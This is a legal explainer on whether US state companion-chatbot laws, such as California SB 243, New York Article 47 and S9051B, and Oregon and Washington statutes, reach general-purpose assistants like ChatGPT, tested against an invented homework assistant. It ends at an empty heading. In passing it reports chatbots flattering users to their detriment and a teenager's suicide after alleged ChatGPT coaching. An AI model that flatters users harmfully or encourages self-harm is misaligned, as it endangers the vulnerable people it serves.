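# Should general-purpose AI assistants fall under rules written for companion chatbots?

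## What is the dispute about, and how did it arise?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Most widely used chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Since 2025, American state legislatures have written special rules for companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with their users. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a plain-language definition of a companion chatbot as a system that remembers earlier conversations, carries on a continuing discussion of the user's personal life, and asks unprompted emotional questions.

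The dispute is over whether the rules for companion chatbots should also apply to general-purpose assistants. These are chatbots that companies offer for open-ended tasks such as writing, study and search, and do not sell as friends or partners. Some people still confide in them, and an assistant can reply with output that expresses or invites a personal bond, such as claims of feelings, unprompted concern or attempts to keep a user from leaving. This field calls such output relational behavior.

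Replika is a companion app. Its user creates a single named character, and the company sells the relationship with that character. Character.AI is a character platform, where people build personas and talk to those built by others, such as a historical figure, a language tutor or a boyfriend. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that opens with an empty text box. When California passed its first companion chatbot law in October 2025, Rowe (2025), in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, listed OpenAI alongside Character.AI and Replika as companies that would have to comply. The statute names no company, and much of the dispute is about whether it covers OpenAI.

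### One model, many products

The same language model can run all of these products. They differ mostly in what a company adds to the model, beginning with its instructions. The company writes these in ordinary sentences and places them before every conversation, where the user normally never sees them. A tutoring firm might tell the model to lead a pupil through an algebra problem without giving away the answer, while a retailer might tell it to discuss only orders and returns. A companion company might give it a name, a childhood and an affectionate manner, and tell it to stay in character.

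Memory also comes from outside the model, which typically carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Other software saves notes or transcripts and feeds the relevant parts back in with the user's next message. This is how a chatbot can ask on Thursday about the job interview the user mentioned on Monday. Memory is useful for a tutor as well as a simulated partner, since a tutor needs to know which topics the student struggled with last week. The interface also affects how replies feel to the user. A sentence that feels like a result under a search box feels like a message from someone when it comes with a face, a voice and an evening notification.

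Companies also train their models further and add filters, so products that share a model can behave quite differently in ordinary use. But users can give instructions too, and it takes only one line to ask an assistant to play a loving partner. Whether it goes along depends on its training and the company's policies, regardless of how the app store listing describes it. The product label is therefore weak evidence of what the system can do, though it is a decent guide to what the company wants its customers to do.

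*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an overview from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, found that chatbots are used in customer service, tutoring, wellness apps, voice assistants and companionship, and that one chatbot often fills several of these roles at once. Many bills don't make clear whether a support bot that also answers general questions still counts as a customer service tool.

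### Who answers for a chatbot, and to whom

State chatbot laws put their duties on the operator, the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, stress that the organization that offers a bot to the public is responsible for it, whichever model the bot runs on. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but if a clothing store licenses an OpenAI model for a chatbot on its own website, the store is the operator of that chatbot. Definitions vary slightly. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also covers anyone who "controls access" to a companion chatbot, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) includes an operator's subsidiaries and affiliates.

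The dispute extends beyond a few famous assistants. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*, a law firm's warning to clients, suggests that Oregon's law could reach a hospital system with a patient chatbot, a university with an AI tutor or a retailer whose support portal follows up on purchases. *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns that a company that wants its chatbot to build brand loyalty could unintentionally bring it under Washington's companion chatbot law.

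The state, users or both may sue an operator that breaks the rules. New York relies only on attorney general enforcement, in which the state's chief legal officer sues on the public's behalf. WSHU (2025) reported that under the state's first companion law, the attorney general can seek penalties that help fund suicide prevention programs. The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and lets the attorney general seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

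A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state to act. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, Oregon's statute leaves enforcement entirely to such lawsuits, with no role for the attorney general, and a user who suffers a loss or other injury can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives injured people the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Potential liability from these fixed sums is greatest for products with many users. If 10,000 people could each prove an injury from a single violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million before fees, which helps to explain why operators of popular assistants care so much about whether a companion law covers them.

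Attorneys general can sometimes sue chatbot companies without a chatbot statute. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

### How the laws arrived

The legislation followed reports of deaths. By early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had counted 13 lawsuits over chatbots, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to, and noted that the new bills closely tracked the complaints in those cases. One prominent suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a character platform. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and his family's claims against OpenAI drew attention to products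 not marketed as companions.

New York acted first with Article 47, which legislators passed as part of the state budget and which took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thinking, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It has similar disclosure and crisis referral requirements and adds duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors.

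Newsom vetoed a stricter children's bill, AB 1064, that year. In his veto message, reproduced in a later California Legislature analysis, he called the interactions that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to any approach that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026, building on SB 243. His objection was an early form of the problem with assistants. Teenagers would lose little that most adults would defend if a romance app were tightly restricted, but they would lose a good deal more if the same restriction applied to a tool for homework and research.

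In 2026, chatbot bills spread to most states. During the spring sessions, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 of them in 34 states. About half were specifically on companion chatbots, and sponsorship was split almost evenly between the parties. The organization's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) later listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed HB 2225 on March 24, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 on March 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

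*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. Totals differ between trackers because some also count laws on mental health chatbots or on simple disclosure, such as those Utah and Maine passed in 2025.

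California and New York, the early movers, each then passed a second, stricter law. California's SB 1119 is titled "Adam's Law," after Adam Raine. *A Victory for Children*, a statement from the bill's three authors published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, presents it as an extension of SB 243 and describes Raine's death as the result of "coaching by ChatGPT." The bill passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. CalMatters reported that OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." On October 28, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bans a list of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. Its assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, had also cited Raine's death in arguing for the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions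 in NY Bill*.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Who can sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 2025, with the state budget | November 5, 2025 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | October 13, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Injured people |
| Washington, HB 2225 | March 24, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general and injured people |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | March 31, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Injured people |
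| California, SB 1119 | September 10, 2026 | Main duties on July 1, 2027 | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
| New York, S9051B | October 28, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general |

A death involving a general-purpose assistant gave two laws about "companions" much of their momentum. In the statement from Padilla's office, Raine's parents refer to "AI companionship chatbots," though OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an assistant. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology firms, by contrast, have tried to write the safety rules to exclude some of their key products.

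### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether assistants "should be covered" are often arguing about different things, and it helps to pull these apart.

People disagree about whether companion chatbot laws, as written, already cover general-purpose assistants. The answer can vary by state, because some definitions depend on what a system can do, some on how it behaves in conversation, and some on what its maker designed it for. California's Adam's Law takes its definition of "companion chatbot" directly from SB 243, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If ChatGPT does not meet that 2025 definition, Adam's Law does not apply to the product that Adam Raine used.

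Whether the laws should cover assistants depends on how often people form attachments to them, how assistants respond when this happens, and how much the safeguards would burden people who only want help with an essay. A court cannot settle this question by interpreting the current laws. A judge might find that an assistant meets the California definition, and a legislator might reasonably regard that result as an accident of drafting and vote to amend the definition.

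Part of the dispute is whether laws should regulate chatbots by product category at all. Most companion laws are category rules, which apply only to products of a named kind. The alternative is a feature rule, which restricts a particular feature or kind of output in any chatbot that has it. For instance, a state could forbid every chatbot to tell a child that it has feelings, without deciding what sort of product the child was using. Someone can therefore want strong protections in ChatGPT and still think it a mistake to get them by calling ChatGPT a companion.

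New York's S9051B lists twelve unsafe features, including claims to human emotions, flattery and the use of personal details from an earlier session. It bars operators from providing these features to minors and to anyone whose age the operator has not checked. The ban applies to almost any open-ended generative chatbot, although the statute calls all of these systems "covered AI companions." A rule this broad largely avoids the argument over which chatbots count as companions, but it raises another over which behavior is prohibited. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

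## How do state laws define a companion chatbot, and does a general assistant fit?

A companion chatbot law binds only the operators of chatbots that meet its definition, and legislators have not agreed on a definition. The Future of Privacy Forum counted eleven ways of defining a chatbot in the bills it was tracking in early 2026, three of them specific to companion chatbots. Under a capability test, coverage depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker built or sold it for. Under a behavior test, it depends on what the system does in conversation, and under an intent test, on what the maker designed or marketed the system to do.

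*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), the chart behind that count, gives an example of each test: California's SB 243 for capability, New York's Article 47 for behavior, and the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, for intent. The labels describe drafting styles, and real statutes mix them, so determining whether a law covers a given product requires checking each element of the law's definition.

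### An assistant to test them on

Suppose a company sells an assistant called Inkwell for homework and writing. It runs on a large language model and will discuss whatever a user brings up. It keeps notes on earlier chats, including that one student is halfway through an essay on the Dust Bowl and tends to write her introductions last. If she writes that she has had a horrible day and wants comfort, it comforts her kindly, in the first person. It never brings up feelings first, and its advertising doesn't mention friendship.

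Most of these laws also list exclusions, some of which might exempt a product like this one. The results below are for the definitions before any exclusion applies.

### Capability: California and Washington

Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, a companion chatbot has to be an AI system, let people talk to it in everyday language, and give "adaptive, human-like responses" to what they say. The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (human-seeming traits) and by being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

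Inkwell plainly meets the first three. The fourth is open to argument because the statute does not define "social needs." While the bill was pending, a coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, asked whether a chatbot running a practice job interview would meet a social need. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, answered with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Maslow described social needs as the drive to belong, which people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. In the committee's view, a practice interview does not meet a social need. A chatbot comes within the bill if someone designs or uses it in a way that begins to fulfill those needs.

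Comforting a miserable student is much closer to friendship than running a practice interview is. A student who turns to Inkwell for comfort every night is using it in the way the committee described. The statute requires only that the system be capable of this, so it doesn't matter that most students never try. TechNet's coalition also doubted that drawing on earlier queries amounts to sustaining a relationship. The committee replied that recalling past conversations is what lets a chatbot build emotional rapport over time. Notes about an essay do little to sustain a relationship, but the same software would also store a note about a breakup.

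A smaller doubt is whether "including by" means that a chatbot needs both human-seeming traits and a lasting relationship, or introduces these as two examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs. "Including" normally introduces examples, and on that reading an assistant that remembers nothing could still qualify. Inkwell has both features, so it is probably a companion chatbot in California under either reading.

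Washington's HB 2225 follows the same model. It covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features," and that "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions." The definition does not mention social needs. Gluck and Fryc listed the bill under behavior in February 2026, but *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) classed the enacted version as a capability test, and the final wording supports the later label.

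California's law is narrower than Washington's in one respect and may be broader in another. California requires that a chatbot meet social needs and Washington does not, so a tutor with a lasting but purely practical relationship to a pupil fits Washington's wording more easily. But Washington requires a lasting relationship, while California may treat one only as an example, so a warm chatbot that forgets everything overnight has a better defense in Washington. Gluck's suggestion that the phrase about social needs may make California's law slightly broader is therefore only partly right. Inkwell remembers its users and talks to them like a person, so it probably falls under both laws.

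### Behavior: New York's first law and Oregon

Article 47, New York's 2025 law, covers fewer products. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an "AI companion" is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by doing three things:

- retaining information on earlier sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and "facilitate ongoing engagement";
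- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A system must do all three to meet the definition, because the statute joins them with "and." The relationship need not be romantic, since the definition also covers platonic interactions and companionship.

Inkwell does the first of these things every day. It would do the third if a student spent weeks talking to it about a breakup, but not if those conversations were about thesis statements. It doesn't ask unprompted questions about feelings, which is enough to exclude it from Article 47.

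This ground for exclusion is narrower than it looks. Suppose the student asks for comfort and Inkwell ends its reply with "What do you think is making you feel like this?" Although she raised the subject, the question arguably goes beyond a direct response to what she typed. The model generated it without anyone at the company writing it, and might generate thousands of others the same evening. An operator that relies on the missing element therefore has to make sure that the model doesn't ask about feelings, and check again whenever it updates the model.

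The "behavior" label is also incomplete, because New York's definition opens by requiring that a system be "designed to simulate" a relationship, and design is a matter of intent. The definition therefore combines intent and behavior, and an operator could still dispute the design of a chatbot that showed all three behaviors.

Oregon's SB 1546 has nearly the same structure. The final text, which Gluck presents alongside the other two states' laws, requires that the system be "designed to simulate" a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship or companionship, again through memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's update for clients, also describes Oregon's definition as behavioral. Oregon words the second element slightly differently, counting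 questions that "suggest or concern emotional topics." That might include "Did things get any better with your roommate?" even though the question mentions no emotion. Inkwell asks no such questions unprompted, so it falls outside Oregon's definition too.

Small changes to the wording of this element can determine whether many products are covered. Gluck and Fryc noted that the versions introduced in Virginia and Tennessee did not require the unprompted questions to be about emotions. Under such wording, "Shall we go back to your outline?" could satisfy the element, and any AI tutor that asks unprompted questions would meet one more part of the definition of a companion. California's legislature also used the New York model in AB 1064, the children's bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. AB 1064's restrictions were stricter than SB 243's, but Gluck and Fryc classified its definition as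 the narrower kind.

### Intent: the GUARD Act

As Gluck and Fryc describe it, the federal GUARD Act first defines a chatbot as a system that accepts open-ended input and generates content its developer has not predetermined. It then identifies companions by the developer's intent, as systems designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships.

Inkwell is a chatbot under the first step. It does not meet the marketing half of the second step, because the company sells it only as homework help. Its design is harder to judge from outside. The best evidence would be the company's instructions to the model, the qualities the company rewarded in training and the messages its staff sent one another, but the public rarely sees any of these before a lawsuit. The company may have trained Inkwell to console people well, but consoling someone who asks for it still falls short of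 simulating a relationship with them, so Inkwell most likely falls outside the definition.

Tests based on capability and tests based on intent require different evidence. Anyone with an account can find out in a few hours whether an assistant can act as a friend. A plaintiff trying to show what its maker intended may need a court order for the company's documents, unless an executive has revealed that intent publicly.

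### Definitions that reach almost any chatbot

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to systems that simulate human conversation, whether or not a relationship is involved. Inkwell does this whenever a student uses it, whatever the subject, so its operator would have to rely on an exclusion to avoid coverage.

Definitions of this type vary in breadth. Gluck and Fryc warned that the broadest, which cover any automated system that simulates conversation, may include old customer-service tools that follow a script. Other bills cover only systems that use AI or are open to the general public. In February 2026, Nebraska's legislators were considering three approaches. One bill covered AI that simulates conversation, with no exclusions, and another covered publicly available chatbots, with a long list of exclusions. A third, like a bill in Utah, applied only to human-like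 chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Under that last approach, whether Inkwell was covered would depend partly on how many people used it each month.

New York's second law, S9051B, has about as broad a definition as any of these, though it keeps the word "companion." The New York State Senate text defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs." The definition does not require memory, emotion, a relationship or any particular design. The bill leaves "ongoing" undefined, and the word might exclude a tool that rewrites one paragraph and stops, but it does not exclude Inkwell, which holds conversations.

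S9051B's definition adds that a covered AI companion "includes but is not limited to" an AI companion under Article 47. It adopts the paragraphs of Article 47 that describe an AI companion, but not the paragraph that lists exclusions. S9051B has its own, narrower exceptions. It also leaves Article 47 in force, so from January 1, 2027, Inkwell's operator would have substantial obligations under S9051B but none under Article 47.

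New York's definition of an AI companion covers a homework assistant, even one that never expresses warmth toward users. Public descriptions of the law at its signing conveyed little of this breadth. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Governor Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends." The Associated Press also described the law as a set of restrictions on companion chatbots. Business groups had read the definition more closely. According to Bloomberg Government, the Business Council of New York State called it overly broad and argued in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools. The council was right about the breadth, but whether the law amounts to a ban depends on its prohibitions and on how operators check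 ages.

### The same assistant with one more feature

Now suppose the company notices that unhappy students stop working, and adds a check-in without changing its advertising. When a student opens the app, Inkwell sometimes begins with "You sounded worn down on Tuesday. How are you feeling now?"

The answer also stays the same in California and Washington. Inkwell was already capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, and the check-in only gives a plaintiff better evidence of that capability.

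Under New York's Article 47, the check-in adds the missing element. If the student also talks to Inkwell about her life, all three behaviors are present, and the remaining question is whether the company designed Inkwell to simulate a relationship. The company will reply that it designed the check-in to get essays finished. That may be a good defense if "designed" refers to the company's ultimate purpose. But the statute describes a system designed to simulate a relationship *by* remembering, asking and keeping up the dialogue. This can be read to mean that a company has designed the simulation if it deliberately builds in all three behaviors, whatever it hoped to gain. The second reading seems stronger because almost any operator could name some further purpose, even if only revenue, so the first reading would leave the definition covering very little. The same reasoning applies in Oregon.

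The check-in also matters under the GUARD Act's approach, where either design or marketing can bring a product under the definition. A company that writes a feature to ask about feelings has made a design decision about emotional interaction, even if its advertising doesn't mention it. With the check-in, Inkwell goes from probably outside the definition to uncertain.

New York's S9051B already covered Inkwell before the new feature was added, but the operator may not offer that feature to minors because the law lists unprompted questions about a user's emotions as unsafe. Under the state's Article 47, the same behavior helps determine whether a chatbot is a companion.

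| Law or bill | What the definition depends on | Inkwell as first sold | Inkwell with the check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Being capable of meeting social needs | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| New York, Article 47 | Design, plus memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Not covered | Probably covered, if the student confides in it |
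| Oregon, SB 1546 | Design, plus nearly the same three behaviors | Not covered | Probably covered, if the student confides in it |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Design or marketing to simulate a relationship | Probably not covered | Uncertain |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Simulating human conversation | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| New York, S9051B | Ongoing, adaptive responses from generative AI | Covered | Covered, and the check-in is unlawful for minors |

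The definitions also give operators different incentives. Inkwell's maker can avoid Article 47 and the Oregon law by deleting the check-in, and legislators who dislike chatbots that ask about users' feelings unprompted may be content with that. To avoid California's law, the company would instead have to make Inkwell incapable of meeting a social need, which in practice might mean refusing a student who asks for kindness.

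### Does SB 243 cover ChatGPT?

Inkwell is invented, but the argument over whether California's definition covers ChatGPT and Gemini has continued since SB 243 was in committee. The answer now matters more because Adam's Law (SB 1119) uses the same definition, so an operator outside it is subject to neither law. Adam's Law will require operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters (2026).

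The best support for a narrow reading is the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis prepared for the floor vote on SB 243. It contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with platforms such as Replika and Character.AI that are "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots." A company defending a general-purpose assistant could quote this to show that legislators had a different sort of product in mind.

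Quoting that sentence would be risky because its contrast is about marketing, which the definition doesn't mention. The sentence also comes from the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which went on to reject the defendant's conclusion. TechNet's coalition had complained that the definition still included general-purpose models, which it considered much less likely to be mistaken for people. The committee did not dispute that they were included. It answered that the bill was about harmful emotional attachment, that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and that "including general-purpose models in the scope of the bill is essential." As evidence, it cited chatbots' tendency toward sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement to the user's detriment, and a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT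 after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. The later floor analysis omits this passage but refers members to the committee's work for the full discussion.

A defendant has a better argument about timing. The July analysis dealt with a draft that exempted only customer-service bots. The enacted law also exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity and technical assistance, and an operator could argue that legislators added these words to exempt assistants. However, the core of the definition stayed the same, and a product that will discuss anything is hard to describe as used "only" for those purposes. TechNet's complaint that the bill covers general-purpose models appears again in the September analysis, but in almost the same words as in July, so it is weak evidence of how the industry understood the later exemptions.

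Lawyers who read the final text interpreted the definition broadly. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a law firm's blog post, concluded that it "presumably aims to capture most general-purpose LLMs on the market today." The firm noted that the European Union's AI Act applies according to a system's intended purpose, whereas California's SB 243 requires only that a chatbot be capable of meeting social needs. ZwillGen considers an assistant likely to be covered if a user can prompt it to show human-like qualities and it can handle "multi-turn interactions." This test is a little looser than the statute, which refers to a relationship across multiple interactions, because a single conversation can have many turns. The difference would matter for an assistant without memory, and much less for one that recalls earlier chats. Gluck is more cautious,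 writing that capability wording "may capture" tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function.

By the summer of 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and its main industry critic, TechNet, agreed that the definition of a companion chatbot could cover general-purpose assistants, but disagreed about whether it should. The committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of SB 1119, states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots." It points out that many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had likened ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and announced that it could "act like a friend." Such remarks would help a plaintiff even more under an intent test. TechNet, which opposed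 parts of the bill, objected that SB 243's definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems," including productivity assistants that a 17-year-old uses for school work, which closely resemble Inkwell.

TechNet's agreement is somewhat less convincing because opponents of a bill have an incentive to describe it as sweeping in order to get it narrowed. A company whose trade group said this to legislators could still argue the opposite in court. The committee's statement comes from a 2026 staff analysis, which is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2025. It is better evidence for Adam's Law, since the legislature adopted the old definition for that law after its staff had written that it could reach ChatGPT. It would also be odd for a law named after Adam Raine to exclude ChatGPT, the product he used.

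On balance, the text probably covers a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users, unless an exclusion applies, but none of these documents settles the matter. Committee analyses and law firm posts do not bind a court, and the committee's 2026 analysis relies on product features and an executive's remarks without citing a ruling or a regulator's guidance on the definition. SB 243 assigns no agency to interpret it. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention receives reports from operators and posts the data, but the statute leaves enforcement to people who can show an injury, so a binding interpretation would probably have to come from one of their lawsuits.

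The annual reports that every operator of a companion chatbot must file starting on July 1, 2027 may provide an earlier indication. Each operator must tell the office how many times it referred users to crisis services. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic file, they will be acting as though the definition covers their assistants. If they don't, a plaintiff will be able to cite the missing report.

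## Which exemptions could take an assistant out of these laws?

An assistant that meets a law's definition is still exempt if one of the law's exclusions applies. According to Eichen and Leong, most of the twelve state laws exclude customer service bots, internal business tools, video game characters and stand-alone voice-assistant devices. Several also exclude educational tools or chatbots limited to one narrow topic. The categories are similar across states, but their conditions differ widely, and few of them suit a product like Inkwell, the invented homework assistant that will talk about anything.

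### "Only," "unable" and "primarily"

AGORA's database entry *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the law, which excludes a bot that is "used only" for customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information," internal research or technical assistance. Most of what students do with Inkwell is productivity, so its operator would have a decent argument if the statute said "mainly." But "used" refers to what people do with the bot, and a student who asks Inkwell for comfort after a horrible day is using it for something else. The word "only" also greatly weakens any argument that a court should ignore a few stray conversations.

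New York's S9051B has a different condition. It exempts a chatbot that an operator offers "solely" for customer service, or for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, but only if the chatbot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose." A chatbot that can discuss other topics doesn't meet this condition, even if no user has ever raised them. Inkwell can discuss a breakup, so it doesn't qualify.

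A clothing store's support bot is a harder case. The store can instruct the underlying model to discuss only orders and returns, but a persistent customer may still get it to write a poem about grief. If "unable" means that no customer could ever get the bot off topic, hardly any bot that runs on a large language model would qualify. Old scripted bots would qualify, but they don't need the exemption because S9051B applies only to generative AI. The exemption would therefore have almost no effect under this strict reading, which is a good reason for a court to accept a bot that reliably refuses to change the subject.

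The version of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) that the House passed in April excludes software "primarily designed" for shopping, payments, returns or customer support. It also excludes software "primarily designed and marketed" for businesses to use in their operations, productivity, research or training. Because of the word "primarily," an office assistant can occasionally console an unhappy employee and remain exempt in Colorado, but it could lose the California exclusion for the same conversation.

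### Support desks, workplaces, games and speakers

Customer service is the most common exclusion, but Eichen and Leong note that Georgia and Washington bring a customer service bot back under the law if it sustains a relationship across multiple interactions, elicits emotional responses, or both. Suppose a customer tells a store's bot that she is returning a coat because her father has died, and the bot asks how she is coping when she comes back a week later. A plaintiff could argue that the law now covers the bot, even if the store only wanted to seem considerate.

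New York State Senate bill S9051B exempts systems that a business uses for internal purposes or employee productivity, and this exemption omits the requirement that the chatbot be unable to leave its topic. An employer could give Inkwell to its staff for work and would probably keep the exemption even if an employee asked it about a divorce. In practice, the exemption mainly spares employers from checking their workers' ages.

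California excludes a chatbot in a video game only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Colorado's April text also requires dialogue focused on the game, and has a similar exclusion for theme park characters. New York's S9051B has no exclusion for games, so a blacksmith in a fantasy game who chats through a generative model and speaks as though alive could be an unsafe feature for a 15-year-old.

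Colorado also excludes some educational tools. The House version of the bill excluded a "narrowly tailored" tool that supports specific and limited purposes in a school setting and is not designed to simulate emotional companionship. A Senate committee then deleted the words "narrowly tailored." Inkwell would have a fair claim to this exclusion if a school licensed it for writing lessons, but a weak one if the same pupils downloaded it at home.

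California excludes a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant, but only if it neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that just sets timers and plays music meets those conditions, but one running a current language model with memory doesn't.

The Colorado General Assembly bill, as introduced in February, unconditionally excluded voice assistants for consumer devices, so a speaker's operator would have had no duty to refer a child who discussed suicide with it to a crisis line. The House limited the exclusion to assistants that cannot generate sexually explicit output or "maintain dialogue" on suicide or self-harm. It also extended the exclusion to assistants that respond to text, which might cover the one built into a phone. The Senate committee later replaced "maintain" with "encourage,"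 which makes it easier for a device to answer a child in distress without losing its exemption.

### Chatbots inside other products

The embedded-service exemption, which covers a chatbot inside another product, could do the most to take general-purpose assistants out of these laws. Colorado's bill originally excluded any chatbot that was "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program," as long as the surrounding product was not itself a conversational AI service. Google offers its Gemini assistant inside email and documents, and Meta puts its assistant inside messaging and social apps. This wording could greatly benefit companies that have a popular product to put a chatbot in, but it would do very little for a company whose chatbot is mostly a stand-alone app, such as Replika.

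In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled Oregon's SB 1546, and all except Georgia's added an embedded-service exemption, which Transformer warned could free Meta and Google from complying. The final laws turned out less uniform:

- **Colorado:** The House removed the exemption by April 20. A Senate committee restored a narrower version on May 5, and Governor Jared Polis signed the amended bill on May 29.
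- **Hawaii:** The state passed a law, but Tobey and colleagues list it as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. Eichen and Leong, writing before the governor signed it, said that every law excludes a few uses.
- **Arizona:** The bill passed the House and a Senate committee, but Arizona was not among the states with a companion law on September 1.
- **Georgia:** The March bill lacked the exemption, and the state now has a law.
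- **Nebraska and Idaho:** Both states have laws, although Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee.

Whether the exemption became law is least clear in Nebraska and Idaho. McQue reported in September that some of the laws enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. But Eichen and Leong's July comparison does not list embedded services among the common exclusions. An operator that plans to rely on the exemption in either state needs to confirm that it is in the signed act, since its presence in the March bill is little evidence that it was enacted.

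The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) contains Colorado's restored version, which exempts a feature within other software "that is not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction" and that is neither a conversational AI service nor a feature of a social media platform. Each "that" could describe either the chatbot or the software around it. If both describe the chatbot, the clause exempts only chatbots that are not conversational AI services, which the law didn't cover anyway. If both describe the surrounding software, a chatbot placed directly in a social network might be exempt, because the network is a platform and not a feature of one. The most sensible reading applies the limits on companionship and social media to the chatbot, and requires that the surrounding software not be a conversational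 AI service.

Even this wording may not be final. The Colorado General Assembly's bill history, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), records four more amendments passed on the Senate floor on May 8.

### Google's part

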